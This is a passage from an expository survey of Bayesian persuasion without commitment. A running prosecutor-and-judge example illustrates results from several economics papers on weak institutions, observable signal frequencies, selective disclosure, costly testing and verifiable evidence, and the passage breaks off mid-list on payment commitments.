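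There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the prosecutor chooses the moderate scheme about 99.7 percent of the time. If the report names the moderate scheme, the judge convicts on "guilty". If it names the other scheme, she believes, before seeing the label, that the report has an 80 percent chance of being mistaken, and she convicts on "guilty" 49 percent of the time. The prosecutor wins 49.7 percent of his cases, compared with 50 percent if she saw his choice perfectly. So when the judge's view of the scheme is slightly inaccurate, he can lose everything or almost nothing, depending on which equilibrium they play.

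Something similar happens in the courtroom if reading the rulebook takes a little time. A judge who is sure that the prosecutor uses the 3/7 scheme would learn nothing from the rulebook, so she won't spend even a minute on it. The prosecutor then has no reason to keep to 3/7.

### Wrong guesses

In all these equilibria the judge's guess about the scheme is correct. Suppose instead that her guess is fixed and may be wrong. Let g be the share of innocent defendants she thinks are labeled "guilty". She convicts on "guilty" if g is at most 3/7 and acquits otherwise. The prosecutor, who knows her guess, then chooses the real scheme.

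| Judge's guess g | Her response to "guilty" | Prosecutor's best hidden scheme | Probability of conviction | Her correct decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (he is honest) | convict | label everyone "guilty" | 1 | 30 |
| 3/7 (the standard scheme) | convict | label everyone "guilty" | 1 | 30 |
| 1 (he always says "guilty") | acquit | makes no difference | 0 | 70 |

A judge who has read Kamenica and Gentzkow and assumes that the prosecutor uses their optimal scheme is as easy to fool as a judge who thinks the prosecutor is honest. Both convict every defendant, and both would decide more cases correctly if they ignored him. The conviction rate can exceed Kamenica and Gentzkow's maximum of 0.6 because the judges' posteriors no longer average to the prior of 0.3. For example, the judge who thinks the prosecutor is honest has a posterior of 1 in every case.

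The judge doesn't have to be sure that the prosecutor is honest either, because the average-scheme rule also applies to her doubts. If she thinks he is honest with probability h and says "guilty" about everyone with probability 1 − h, then her average guess is g = 1 − h, and she convicts if h is at least 4/7. She therefore still convicts every defendant he accuses if she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that he is lying.

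Full suspicion protects the judge from being fooled, but it can also make her ignore honest reports. If an honest prosecutor takes over and she keeps acquitting everyone, she frees 30 guilty defendants in every hundred, even though his reports could have made all her decisions correct. Suspicion is still the only one of the three guesses that remains correct when the prosecutor responds optimally to it. If she expects him to say "guilty" about everyone, he may as well do so. If she expects a more honest scheme that would lead her to convict, he will say "guilty" about everyone instead, and her guess will be wrong. She finds out only if she later learns the truth about the people she convicted, and whether that is enough to correct her depends on repeated play.

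## Equilibrium theory: a scheme that the receiver knows only in part

A judge who knows nothing about the prosecutor's rulebook acquits everyone. Most receivers know a little more. The judge may have read the rulebook and doubt only that the prosecutor's staff followed it in this case, or she may know how many defendants he reports as guilty each year but nothing about how he picks them. Either kind of knowledge can be enough to restore the prosecutor's full payoff of 0.6.

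### A rulebook that may not bind

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a model like Min's from section 1, in which the announced scheme binds only with probability ρ and the receiver can't tell whether it does. Their sender has transparent motives. The model is cheap talk at ρ = 0 and the standard persuasion model at ρ = 1.

Suppose the prosecutor announces a scheme that labels all the guilty and a share x of the innocent "guilty". If that label ever leads to a conviction, an unbound prosecutor uses it for everyone. An innocent defendant therefore gets it with probability ρx + (1 − ρ). The judge convicts only if this is at most 3/7, which requires

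x ≤ 1 − 4/(7ρ).

| Binding probability ρ | Largest share x the announced scheme can mislabel | Innocent people labelled "guilty" in 100 cases: by the scheme / by an unbound prosecutor | Probability of conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/7 | 30 / 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 2/7 | 16 / 14 | 0.6 |
| 2/3 | 1/7 | 7 / 23 | 0.6 |
| 4/7 | 0 | 0 / 30 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | no x is low enough | 0 / 35, if the scheme is honest | 0 |

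The judge tolerates up to thirty false accusations in a hundred cases, whether they come from the announced scheme or from the unbound prosecutor. As ρ falls, the unbound prosecutor makes more of them, so the announced scheme has to make fewer by the same number. At ρ = 4/7 the announced scheme is completely honest and makes none. Below that, the unbound prosecutor alone makes more than thirty, and the judge stops convicting.

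The prosecutor can't reduce this fall by settling for fewer convictions. If some signals lead the judge to convict, an unbound prosecutor sends one of those most likely to produce a conviction in every case he controls. In a hundred cases, these signals are therefore sent for at least 70(1 − ρ) innocent defendants and at most 30 guilty ones. The judge convicts on them only if the innocent don't outnumber the guilty, so convictions are possible only if 1 − ρ is at most 3/7.

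A prosecutor who announces the textbook scheme, with x = 3/7, loses every case if the judge has any doubt (ρ < 1). At ρ = 0.99, an innocent defendant gets the label with probability 0.434, just above the 0.429 that the judge tolerates. The minimum ρ of 4/7 depends on the judge's threshold of 0.5. If she convicted only at a posterior of 0.9, the prosecutor would need ρ to be at least 20/21, and he would win a third of his cases.

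ρ may also differ between states. An autocrat, for example, may find it easier to lean on the media when the economy is rich. Lipnowski and colleagues extend their result to this case, and in the courtroom only the ρ for innocent defendants turns out to matter. Bound or not, the prosecutor wants to label the guilty "guilty".

### Relying on the better equilibrium

The 0.6 is the prosecutor's payoff in his best equilibrium, and at low values of ρ there are worse ones. Suppose ρ = 0.6 and the announced scheme is honest. In 100 cases, the scheme handles 18 guilty and 42 innocent defendants, and the unbound prosecutor handles 12 guilty and 28 innocent ones. If he mislabels all 40 of his, the judge's posterior probability of guilt is 18/46, or 0.39, after "guilty" and lower after "innocent". She acquits everyone, so he has no reason to label differently.

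This behavior is strange for a prosecutor, but it is an equilibrium. When ρ is 0.7 or less, a similar equilibrium exists for every scheme he could announce. Above 0.7, he can rule out such equilibria by announcing an honest scheme, because even if he mislabels every innocent defendant he controls, "guilty" still means that guilt is more likely than not.

In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski and colleagues prove a general version of this. As ρ approaches 1, the sender's worst equilibrium payoff approaches his worst equilibrium payoff under full commitment. With finitely many states and actions, this limit equals the persuasion value for nearly all receiver preferences. So a small doubt about whether the scheme binds lowers the sender's payoff only slightly, even if he can't choose the equilibrium.

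The exceptions are receivers who must rule out some state completely before they do what the sender wants. For example, if a judge convicts only when she is certain of guilt, the prosecutor gets 0.3 at ρ = 1 by revealing the truth. At ρ = 0.999 she never convicts, because no signal can make her certain.

### The capped envelope

For any sender with transparent motives, Lipnowski and colleagues find the best equilibrium payoff by sorting signals into two groups. One group holds the signals that an unbound sender would choose. Let f be their total probability and q₊ the receiver's average posterior after them. Only the announced scheme sends the remaining signals, after which her average posterior is q₋. The sender's best payoff is the maximum of

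f · Q(q₊) + (1 − f) · C(q₋)

over all f, q₊ and q₋ that satisfy two conditions:

- The posteriors average to the prior: f q₊ + (1 − f) q₋ = μ₀.
- In every state ω, f q₊(ω) ≥ (1 − ρ) μ₀(ω), because the signals in the first group must have room for everything that an unbound sender does.

Q is the quasiconcave envelope from section 2, which applies because an unbound sender chooses among signals as a cheap-talk sender does. C is a concave envelope, as in the standard model, except that one first cuts off the payoff graph at height Q(q₊). Without that cap, the announced scheme could include a signal with a higher payoff than the one the unbound sender uses, and he would switch to it. For the prosecutor, f = 0.6, q₊ = 0.5 and q₋ = 0. The second condition for innocent defendants becomes 0.6 × 0.5 ≥ 0.7(1 − ρ), which again gives ρ ≥ 4/7.

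Sudden drops like the prosecutor's are common. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a sender avoids them at every prior and every ρ only if, in every state, he would get his best possible payoff from a receiver who knew the state, and such a sender does not need commitment.

Min's version lets the sender's payoff depend on the state. Lipnowski and colleagues report that a higher ρ never hurts Min's sender, and that in a well-known cheap-talk example both sides do better with some commitment than with none. All of these models assume that the receiver knows ρ and the announced scheme. Zhang and Li instead ask how she could learn the resulting mixture from certified records. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) varies the sender's commitment in the laboratory.

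### Receivers who gain from a weaker sender

The judge is right in 70 cases out of 100 whatever ρ is. Some other receivers do better when the sender is less credible, as Lipnowski and colleagues show in an example with a central bank.

A head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and orders a bank to report on the economy, which is good or bad with equal probability. The firm invests 2 units if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, nothing if that probability is below 1/4, and 1 unit otherwise. The bank produces the report as announced if it withstands the leader's pressure, which happens with probability ρ.

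| Binding probability ρ | Leader's payoff (average investment) | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 or more | 1.5 | 1/4 |
| from 2/3 to 3/4 | 2ρ | 1 − ρ |
| below 2/3 | 1 | 1/4 |

At ρ = 1 the leader orders a report that is right three times out of four. The firm invests 2 after "good" and 1 after "bad", and earns 1/4, the same profit as with no report. At ρ = 2/3 the leader has to order an honest report, because the firm would not believe "good" from a less honest one. "Good" then raises the firm's belief that the economy is good to 3/4. After "bad", the firm knows the economy is bad, so it invests nothing and avoids a loss. Its profit rises to 1/3, the highest at any ρ.

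The firm gains because the leader's best report at ρ = 1 softens the bad news. "Bad" still leaves a one-in-four chance that the economy is good, which is just enough for a small investment. When pressure on the bank makes "good" less credible, the leader can restore its credibility only by reporting "good" more often when the economy is good, and this makes "bad" worse news. The prosecutor's bad news can't get worse, because his "innocent" signal already reveals innocence. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, outside knife-edge cases, the receiver prefers the less credible sender for some prior and some pair of ρ values, unless the sender is like the prosecutor. A sender is like the prosecutor if, whenever only two states are possible, he can do as well as possible with signals that each either reveal the state or earn him his highest feasible payoff.

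### Seeing how often each signal is sent

Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, note that outsiders can often count signals that they can't check. For example, many universities publish their grade distributions, and anyone can tally a credit agency's ratings. In their model, the sender can't commit to a scheme, but the receiver sees how often each signal is sent, so the sender can deviate unnoticed only if he keeps those frequencies the same. They call a scheme credible if no such deviation benefits the sender, given how the receiver responds to each signal.

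In the courtroom, the judge would know that the prosecutor labels 60 percent of defendants "guilty". If he labelled everyone "guilty", she would notice and ignore him. He could still label a guilty defendant "innocent" and an innocent one "guilty", but he would win 60 convictions per 100 defendants either way. The 3/7 scheme is therefore credible, and he gets 0.6 without being bound to it. Publishing the share of "guilty" labels once a year gives him the same payoff as a ρ of 4/7.

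The general test uses the same idea. Take any list of pairs (ω₁, a₁), …, (ωₙ, aₙ) of states and actions that occur together under the scheme, and let each state take the next pair's action, with the last state taking the first action. The scheme is credible if and only if no such rotation raises the sender's total payoff:

Σ u(ωᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ Σ u(ωᵢ, aᵢ₊₁).

Rotations are enough because any change that preserves the frequencies can be broken down into them. If the sender's payoff depends only on the action, both sides add up the same numbers, so every scheme passes. Every scheme also passes if the payoff is the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the action.

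The prosecutor passes only because he is indifferent, so the result is delicate. He would be equally happy to label 60 of the 70 innocent defendants "guilty" and everyone else "innocent", in which case the judge would decide only 10 cases in 100 correctly. If finding out who is guilty took any effort or money, he would label 60 people "guilty" at random instead, and a judge who expected this would acquit everyone.

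Two of Lin and Liu's examples show how a slight preference between guilty and innocent defendants also settles the matter, one way or the other. Both use the courtroom's numbers, but with good cases instead of guilty defendants and "pass" instead of "guilty".

A school gets a payoff of 2 when an employer hires one of its strong students and 1 when an employer hires a weak one. Swapping a strong student for a weak one would lower the school's payoff by 1, so the scheme is credible.

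A used-car dealer gets 2 for any car she sells, but an unsold car is worth 1 to her if it is good and nothing if it is bad, so she would rather sell the bad cars and keep the good ones. Under the best visible scheme she passes 60 cars in 100, and she can fail all 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones without changing the count. No scheme avoids this problem. On average the cars aren't good enough to buy, so if one signal led buyers to buy, another would have to lead them not to, and she would swap good cars under the first signal for bad cars under the second. She therefore can't tell buyers anything useful, and she sells nothing.

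### Which number has to be visible

In these examples a scheme consists of the share y of good cases that pass and the share x of bad cases that pass. A receiver might see both shares, only the overall pass rate 0.3y + 0.7x, or only one of the two shares. The table gives the sender's best payoff per case in each situation. Lin and Liu's results supply the first two columns, and the last two follow from how the sender would set the share that the receiver can't see.

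| Sender | Receiver sees x and y | Sees the pass rate | Sees only x | Sees only y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| School | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Car dealer | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

For all three senders, it is enough that the receiver sees x, the share of bad cases that pass. Each sender then wants to pass every good case, so the receiver can infer that y, the share of good cases that pass, is 1. Seeing only y is useless, because every sender would also pass all the bad cases. For example, a prosecutor gains nothing by proving only that his tests never miss a guilty person.

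Seeing the pass rate is enough if the sender would not want to pass bad cases in place of good ones while keeping the total number of passes fixed. Lin and Liu generalize this to states and actions that run from low to high. If a higher state makes a higher action more attractive to the receiver and less attractive to the sender, the receiver learns nothing useful. If it makes the higher action more attractive to both and the receiver has only two actions, seeing how often each message is sent is as good as seeing the scheme.

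When there are more than two actions, a sender whose interests run in the same direction as the receiver's can still lose out, because she can't commit to keeping her signals vague. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, the state is high with probability 0.6 and the receiver has four actions. The sender likes the two middle actions and dislikes the extremes. With a visible scheme, she would send two vague signals, each leading to a middle action, and her payoff would be about 0.84, compared with 0.80 if she said nothing. But she sends each vague signal in both states, and by swapping signals between states she can match the higher middle action to the high state more often, which she prefers. A receiver who expected this would trust the signals more and take the extreme actions, and the sender would be worse off than if she had said nothing.

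Lin and Liu also apply their test to the market for lemons, George Akerlof's model in which buyers who can't judge quality offer too little for the owners of good cars to sell. A seller whose scheme buyers could see would reveal each car's quality and sell every car at its value to buyers. If buyers see only how often she sends each message, no credible disclosure earns her more than disclosing nothing.

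The judge could learn the frequencies by watching the prosecutor for long enough. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, shows that a sender with transparent motives can then get the full persuasion value even if the receiver never learns the truth about any case. This holds for very patient players and allows each of them to be very slightly off their best response. As Jain notes, Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos used a stricter notion of equilibrium and found that such a sender gains nothing from repetition. It is not surprising that the answer depends on the notion of equilibrium, since the prosecutor is indifferent about whom he labels.

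### Seeing who sends the signals

Firms often persuade through customers who post reviews, and campaigns often persuade through their supporters. *Persuasion Through Reviewers* (Zhang, 2026) models each reviewer as a fixed rule that turns the state into a signal. The sender, who has transparent motives, chooses the mix of reviewers, and the receiver meets one at random. If every possible rule is available, the sender can reproduce any signaling scheme by choosing the right mix. The receiver sees only the total share of each group of reviewers, such as "verified buyers", so the sender can secretly replace one reviewer with another from the same group.

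Zhang's condition for which schemes the sender can commit to works as follows:

1. Suppose the receiver expects the scheme, and work out what each signal would then earn the sender.
2. In each group, find the reviewers who would earn him the most at those values.
3. The sender can commit to the scheme if and only if some mix of these reviewers alone reproduces it.

The scheme appears in both the first and last steps because the receiver's expectations determine whom the sender would secretly choose. The condition always holds if the receiver sees every reviewer's type, but typically only uninformative schemes satisfy it if she sees nothing.

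In this example, laboratories replace the reviewers. Some are accurate, some always report "guilty" and some always report "innocent". The prosecutor's best scheme sends 4/7 of the cases to accurate laboratories and 3/7 to those that always report "guilty". If the judge can't tell them apart, the prosecutor uses no accurate laboratories, just as he avoided the strict laboratory in section 2, and the judge acquits everyone. If she can see the share of accurate laboratories, she needs no information about the others, since she can assume that they all report "guilty". The required share is 4/7, the same as the smallest ρ that works, because an accurate laboratory has the same effect as a binding honest scheme.

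Hiding the wrong group can therefore lower the payoff even of a sender with transparent motives, who would lose nothing if the receiver saw the signal frequencies instead. Zhang gives two examples in which buyers can't distinguish reviewers who praise everything from reviewers who pan everything. In both, if buyers saw every type, the seller's best scheme would earn 1.4 and require at least one reviewer in ten to pan everything. When buyers can't tell the two types apart, the seller would secretly replace those reviewers with ones who praise everything, so buyers wouldn't believe the seller was using that scheme. In one example, the seller makes the good reviews slightly less convincing and still earns 1.32. In the other, where profit changes in steps with buyers' confidence, the seller earns only about 0.75.

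Zhang concludes that a platform should ask which reviewers it can safely group together before it pays to label them all. With n states and n signals there are nⁿ possible reviewer types, and a platform can leave a fraction (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of them unlabelled without ruling out any persuasion outcome. This fraction is a quarter for n = 2 and approaches 37 percent as n grows. Leaving a quarter unlabelled saves nothing for n = 2, because the four types' shares add up to 1 and the platform can calculate the fourth from the other three. But a platform that knows which signal the seller prefers can group two of the four types together and still make the intended outcome possible.

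Lumping types together can also force the receiver to guess the sender's beliefs, which don't matter when the scheme is visible. Suppose some laboratories report everything backwards and the judge can't tell them from the accurate ones. A prosecutor who thinks 30 percent of defendants are guilty prefers the backward laboratories, which report "guilty" for the other 70 percent, while one who thinks most defendants are guilty prefers the accurate ones. To interpret a report, the judge would need to know which of these prosecutors she faces. She wouldn't need to know this if the group contained only laboratories that always give the same answer, because the prosecutor's choice among those depends only on which label leads to a conviction.

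## Equilibrium theory: evidence and payments in place of a visible scheme

In the last two sections, the prosecutor could put any label on any defendant unless something bound him. A genuine laboratory report gives him less freedom, because he can withhold it but can't change the result or misdescribe the test. Verifiable evidence of this kind can replace a visible scheme and still give him his full payoff of 0.6, provided the judge has some idea of what else he might be withholding.

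If she knows which test he ran, he loses nothing, because she would treat silence as a bad result (Kamenica and Gentzkow's argument in section 1). The argument extends to a test with many results. A sender with the best result shows it, so a sender with the next-best result shows his too, and so on down the list. Escudé credits Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) with showing, similarly, that any sender who can prove exactly what he has learned reveals all of it.

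Persuasion can fail when the judge doesn't know how many tests the prosecutor ran. Suppose he runs the usual test, which implicates 3/7 of innocent defendants, twice and shows her only a "guilty" report. Out of every 100 defendants, about 47 of the 70 innocent ones now produce at least one such report, as do all 30 guilty ones. Although every report is genuine, her posterior is only 0.39, so she acquits.

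### Making up for hidden results

In Arieli and Stewart's model, the sender can run a random number of tests, at least one, and only he knows the number. He designs that many tests however he likes, without knowing the state. He then shows the receiver whichever results he chooses, each with its design. She knows how likely each number of tests is, but sees only what he shows her.

They prove that some equilibrium still gives the sender the full persuasion value if the receiver has a "punishing action", meaning one that is optimal for her under some belief and that the sender likes no better, in any state, than the actions his best scheme leads to. If the sender has transparent motives, the worst of those actions for him is always a punishing action. In the prosecutor example, it is acquittal.

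Their main example is a seller whose product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. The buyer adopts it if she thinks the probability of high quality is at least 3/4. With a visible scheme, the seller would pass every high-quality product and a third of the low-quality ones, and the buyer would adopt with probability 2/3. Now let the number of tests be geometric with parameter r, so that he can run k tests with probability r(1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹ and the average number is 1/r. The equilibrium works as follows:

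1. The seller uses a test that passes every high-quality product and a share r/(r + 2) of low-quality ones. He runs it as often as he can.
2. If the product passes at least once, he shows one pass. Otherwise he shows a failure.
3. A buyer who took the pass at face value would have a posterior of (r + 2)/(2r + 2), which is above 3/4 whenever r is below 1.
4. She knows that he may be hiding failures. A low-quality product fails all k tests with probability (2/(r + 2))ᵏ, which averages to exactly 2/3 over the possible values of k. So a third of low-quality products pass at least once, and her posterior is 3/4.

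| r | Average number of tests | Low-quality products that pass a given test | Posterior at face value | Buyer's actual posterior | Probability of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1/5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 1/21 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 2/3 |

The more retesting the buyer suspects, the stricter the test has to be, and the added strictness offsets the retesting. The seller has no reason to switch to a laxer test, because the buyer turns down any product that comes with a result from a test she didn't expect. The prosecutor can do the same with a test that implicates 3r/(3r + 4) of the innocent. That share is 3/7 when he can run only one test, 27 percent when he averages two and 7 percent when he averages ten. He wins 60 percent of cases in all three situations.

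The judge no longer needs to see the whole investigation, but she still needs to know r. Suppose the prosecutor averages two tests and uses the matching test, while the judge thinks he averages three. Her posterior after a "guilty" report is then 0.45, and he loses every case.

When the sender's payoff depends on the state, the evidence he shows can by itself favor the wrong state. In one of Arieli and Stewart's examples, the states A and B are equally likely, the sender has exactly three tests, and he wants the receiver to lean mildly toward the truth. He uses one test to learn the state and runs another test twice. The repeated test returns "b" 58 percent of the time in state A and 42 percent in state B, so "b" on its own is evidence for A. But he shows a "b" in state B whenever he has one, and in state A only when he has nothing else, so a receiver who sees "b" believes the state is B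 with probability 2/3.

Without a punishing action, the sender may not achieve the payoff from his best scheme. In an example from Arieli and Stewart, a default action always gives the sender a payoff of 1, while the alternative gives him more in the bad state and less in the good one. The receiver must respond to silence with the default action, which the sender prefers in the good state. If the sender has a spare test, he can secretly learn the state and stay silent when it is good, which rules out the best scheme.

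The result also weakens if the sender may have no test, because the receiver can't tell a silent sender with nothing to show from one with something to hide. Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender with transparent motives still gets his full payoff if and only if, in every state, his best scheme leads to his least preferred action with at least the probability that he has no test. The highest such probability is 1/4 for the leader in section 3 who orders an economic report. It is zero for the prosecutor, because his best scheme never acquits a guilty defendant. But if the prosecutor has no test in 5 percent of cases, he loses those cases and wins 60 percent of the rest, so his overall conviction rate falls only from 60 to 57 percent.

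### Proof that the receiver has to believe

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion in a similar model. Their sender has transparent motives and runs a first test in public. He may then run more tests in secret, up to a limit only he knows, and show whichever results he likes. Their motivating example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance and run others after approval.

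In their example, the sender's payoff equals the receiver's action, which is 0, 2 or 3, like the number of units a buyer orders from a seller. She orders nothing if she believes the probability that the product is good is below 1/3, three units if it is above 2/3, and two units in between. If the prior is 0.3, the seller's best visible scheme leaves her at a posterior of 1/3 with probability 0.9 and at 0 otherwise, so he sells 1.8 units on average. He would sell only 0.9 units on average if he revealed the truth.

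Now suppose the seller has an additional secret test that reveals whether the product is good. He runs it when the buyer's posterior is 1/3 and she is about to order two units. He shows her a good result and sells three units, but hides a bad one and still sells two. If the buyer expects this, her belief falls below 1/3 whenever he shows her nothing more, and she orders nothing. This also hurts a seller who has no additional test.

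Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible if the sender would earn more by proving one of the states that the belief still allows. Here, the non-credible beliefs are those strictly between 0 and 2/3. Their main theorem covers settings where higher states make higher actions more attractive to the receiver and the sender always prefers higher actions. If the best scheme never produces a non-credible belief, some equilibrium gives the sender the full persuasion value, however uncertain the receiver is about the sender's capacity. If it produces even one, then for some distributions of capacity the sender's payoff in every equilibrium is below U* by at least a fixed amount.

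The proof compares senders with different capacities. A sender can copy the sender with one fewer test, then use the extra test to reveal the truth and show the result only if it helps. If payoffs were close to U*, each extra test would have to raise the sender's payoff by at least some fixed amount. With enough possible capacities, the most capable sender would have to earn more than the highest payoff in the game, which is impossible.

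What hurts the sender is the receiver's uncertainty about his capacity, and not the secret tests themselves. If she knows that he has exactly five spare tests, he can run five worthless ones and show her all the results, which proves that he is hiding nothing. Dai and colleagues also give a formula for the case where the sender has at most one spare test. For the buyer with a prior of 0.3, it yields these payoffs:

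| Chance that the seller has no spare test | Seller's best equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (the buyer knows which) | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 |
| 1/2 | 1.58 |
| 1/3 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.71 |

The prosecutor doesn't have this problem, because he already gets a conviction at a posterior of 0.5 and would gain nothing by proving guilt. Dai and colleagues note that he can therefore get his full payoff whatever the judge believes about his capacity. But he isn't certain to get it. If he might have any number of tests, there is also an equilibrium in which the judge treats every inconclusive report as a sign that he is hiding proof of innocence, so he reveals the truth in public and wins only 30 percent of cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025) show that their results hold with minor changes if each secret test has a small cost.

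### Why the two models disagree

The public first test does not explain the disagreement. Dai and colleagues say that almost all their results hold without it, as long as the sender can run at least one test. The fact that their sender runs his tests one after another does not explain it either, since Arieli and Stewart's theorem extends to that case.

The papers differ in what the receiver may believe after an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem uses weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which puts no limit on such beliefs. If the seller unexpectedly proves that his product is good, the buyer may still conclude that it is bad and order nothing. He expects this, so he never offers the proof, and the scheme with a posterior of 1/3 remains an equilibrium. Dai and colleagues use a stricter notion, perfect extended Bayesian equilibrium, in which the buyer must give zero probability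 to any state that a disclosed result rules out. She then has to accept the proof and order three units.

In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Arieli and Stewart add a version of their theorem in which the receiver's beliefs must be consistent with the evidence. The sender still gets his full payoff if the receiver can always punish him using a belief consistent with the evidence. With transparent motives, this condition is equivalent to having no non-credible beliefs. So the two papers now agree about which senders are safe, and differ only over how seriously to take equilibria in which the receiver ignores proof.

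Arieli and Stewart partly defend those equilibria by arguing that an unexpected report may change the receiver's beliefs about how many tests the sender ran, and so about what he is hiding. They also point out that the two notions coincide if every test leaves some doubt about the state. But in that case a buyer who sees evidence that is 99.9 percent conclusive can still order nothing, which makes sense only if she suspects that the seller is hiding equally strong evidence on the other side. That suspicion is hard to justify when he has at most one spare test. For the seller of 0, 2 or 3 units, Dai and colleagues' lower payoffs are the better prediction.

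The revised theorem also covers some senders whose payoffs depend on the state. One is a consumer who secretly gathers evidence about how much a product is worth to him and shows some of it to a monopolist to get a lower price. If he shows her anything unexpected, she can assume the highest valuation the evidence allows and charge that much, which leaves him no surplus. This threat is enough for him to do as well as he could by committing in advance.

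### Tests that cost money

In the models so far, tests are free and something outside the sender's control limits their number. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, instead let the sender keep testing for as long as he is willing to pay. They find that he persuades less often than with public tests and that the receiver gets better information. Her decisions also improve as the sender's stakes rise, though one might expect a sender with more at stake to be less trustworthy.

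A simplified courtroom example shows why. Suppose the only available test implicates every guilty defendant and a share e of innocent ones, and each test costs the prosecutor a fraction c of what a conviction is worth to him. After an "innocent" result, he knows the defendant is innocent, but another test would still win a conviction with probability e, so he runs one if e is greater than c. The same is true after every further "innocent" result, so he keeps testing until he gets a "guilty" one. The judge would then learn nothing from a "guilty" report and would acquit everyone.

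The judge can trust the report only if e, the share of innocent defendants the test implicates, is at most c, the cost of a test as a share of the value of a conviction. If c is 5 percent and e is at that limit, the prosecutor wins 33.5 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent under a visible scheme, and the judge decides 96.5 percent correctly, compared with 70 percent. If a conviction becomes twice as valuable to the prosecutor, the limit on e falls to 2.5 percent. To win 60 percent of cases, he would need a test that costs at least 3/7 of the value of a conviction. A low testing cost hurts him because the cost is his only reason to stop testing.

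The receiver may also have to pay to check how the sender designed a test. Felgenhauer (2017), in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, finds that communication then breaks down if the sender can design the test freely and must reveal every result, but that persuasion is possible if he can test in private and hide bad results.

### Certificates for the whole file

Retesting would not help the prosecutor if an auditor reviewed his whole file, including the bad results, and certified how strong the case was. Escudé's model from section 2 works this way because the sender's overall belief determines which messages he can send. For example, a certificate might be available only to a sender who thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.75.

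The prosecutor then collects just enough evidence to earn the certificate, since any more would make "guilty" findings rarer. The judge knows this and assumes that he has barely met the standard. If there is only one certificate, his payoff depends on its standard as follows:

| Lowest belief in guilt that earns the certificate | Probability of conviction | Judge's correct decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|
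| 0.4 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 90 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 100 |

A certificate can completely replace the visible scheme, but only if its standard matches the judge's threshold. Escudé shows that the sender is guaranteed his full payoff, whatever the receiver's thresholds are, only if every level of belief has a message that no less confident sender can use. The best certificate for the receiver is one that requires certainty. The sender then has to learn the whole truth to benefit from it.

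In Escudé's example, the prior is 1/4, and the sender gets 1 if the receiver's belief reaches 0.4 and 3 if it reaches 0.8. With a public test, he would aim for 0.8 and get 0.94 on average. If he learns in secret and can prove only that his belief is at least 0.5, he gets 0.5 on average. If he can also prove that it is at least 0.9, he gets 0.83. A finer set of certificates always helps a sender who can already prove something that gives him a higher payoff than the prior does. It can hurt a sender who can't, because once the receiver knows that he could prove good news, she stops believing him when he claims to know nothing.

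### Senders who already know the truth

All the senders above choose their tests before they know the state. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study a sender with transparent motives who already knows the state. He can make any true statement about it, even a vague one, such as that it is one of several states. The receiver knows that the statement is true, but not why the sender chose it.

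They prove that such a sender gets the full persuasion value if and only if some best scheme meets two conditions. It must lead to one definite action in each state, and in each state it must pay him at least as much as revealing that state would. (The requirement about revealing the state is close to Dai and colleagues' idea of a credible belief.)

The prosecutor's scheme fails because it requires him to treat identical innocent defendants differently. To get some innocent defendants convicted, he would have to say "guilty or innocent" about some guilty defendants. But that statement is true of every innocent defendant, so he would use it for all of them, and the judge would acquit whenever she heard it. He can win only by proving guilt, so he gets a conviction with probability 0.3.

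Titova (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, shows that the prosecutor can again get 0.6 if guilt comes in degrees. Suppose guilt is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the judge wants to convict anyone above 0.7, so that 30 percent of defendants deserve conviction, as before. The prosecutor says whether a defendant's guilt is at least 0.4 or below it. Half of the defendants in the upper group are above 0.7, so the judge convicts the whole group, which is 60 percent of all defendants. The prosecutor can't say that guilt is at least 0.4 when it is lower, because that would be false.

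Titova and Zhang prove that this works whenever the receiver has two actions and the state varies continuously, and that it nearly works when there are many states, each unlikely. Even an irrelevant detail would be enough, as in the grading example in section 2. The prosecutor could say, "He is guilty, or he was born by June 5." That is true of every guilty defendant and of 156/365 of the innocent, so the prosecutor would win 59.9 percent of cases.

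The birthday example also relies on strong assumptions about the evidence. The prosecutor must be able to prove the vague statement without proving anything more precise, and its odd wording must not make the judge suspicious. With more than two actions, a more detailed state may not help. The seller of 0, 2 or 3 units fails with a prior of 0.3 however finely the state varies, because he would rather prove that his product is good and sell three units than sell two.

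### Promises to pay

A sender with no evidence may still be able to sign a contract. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies a sender who can't commit to what he will disclose but can commit to payments that depend on the receiver's action and on the state, which someone verifies later. He may pay the receiver or burn the money. Shopkeepers do something similar when they promise a refund for a defective product.

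The contract works best if a lottery chooses it. Suppose the prosecutor publicly commits to the following:

1. With probability 4/7, he draws a contract under which he must burn twice the value of a conviction whenever the court convicts an innocent person. With probability 3/7, he draws a contract with no penalty.
2. He sees which contract he drew, but the judge does not.
3. He learns whether the defendant is guilty and tells the judge whatever he likes.

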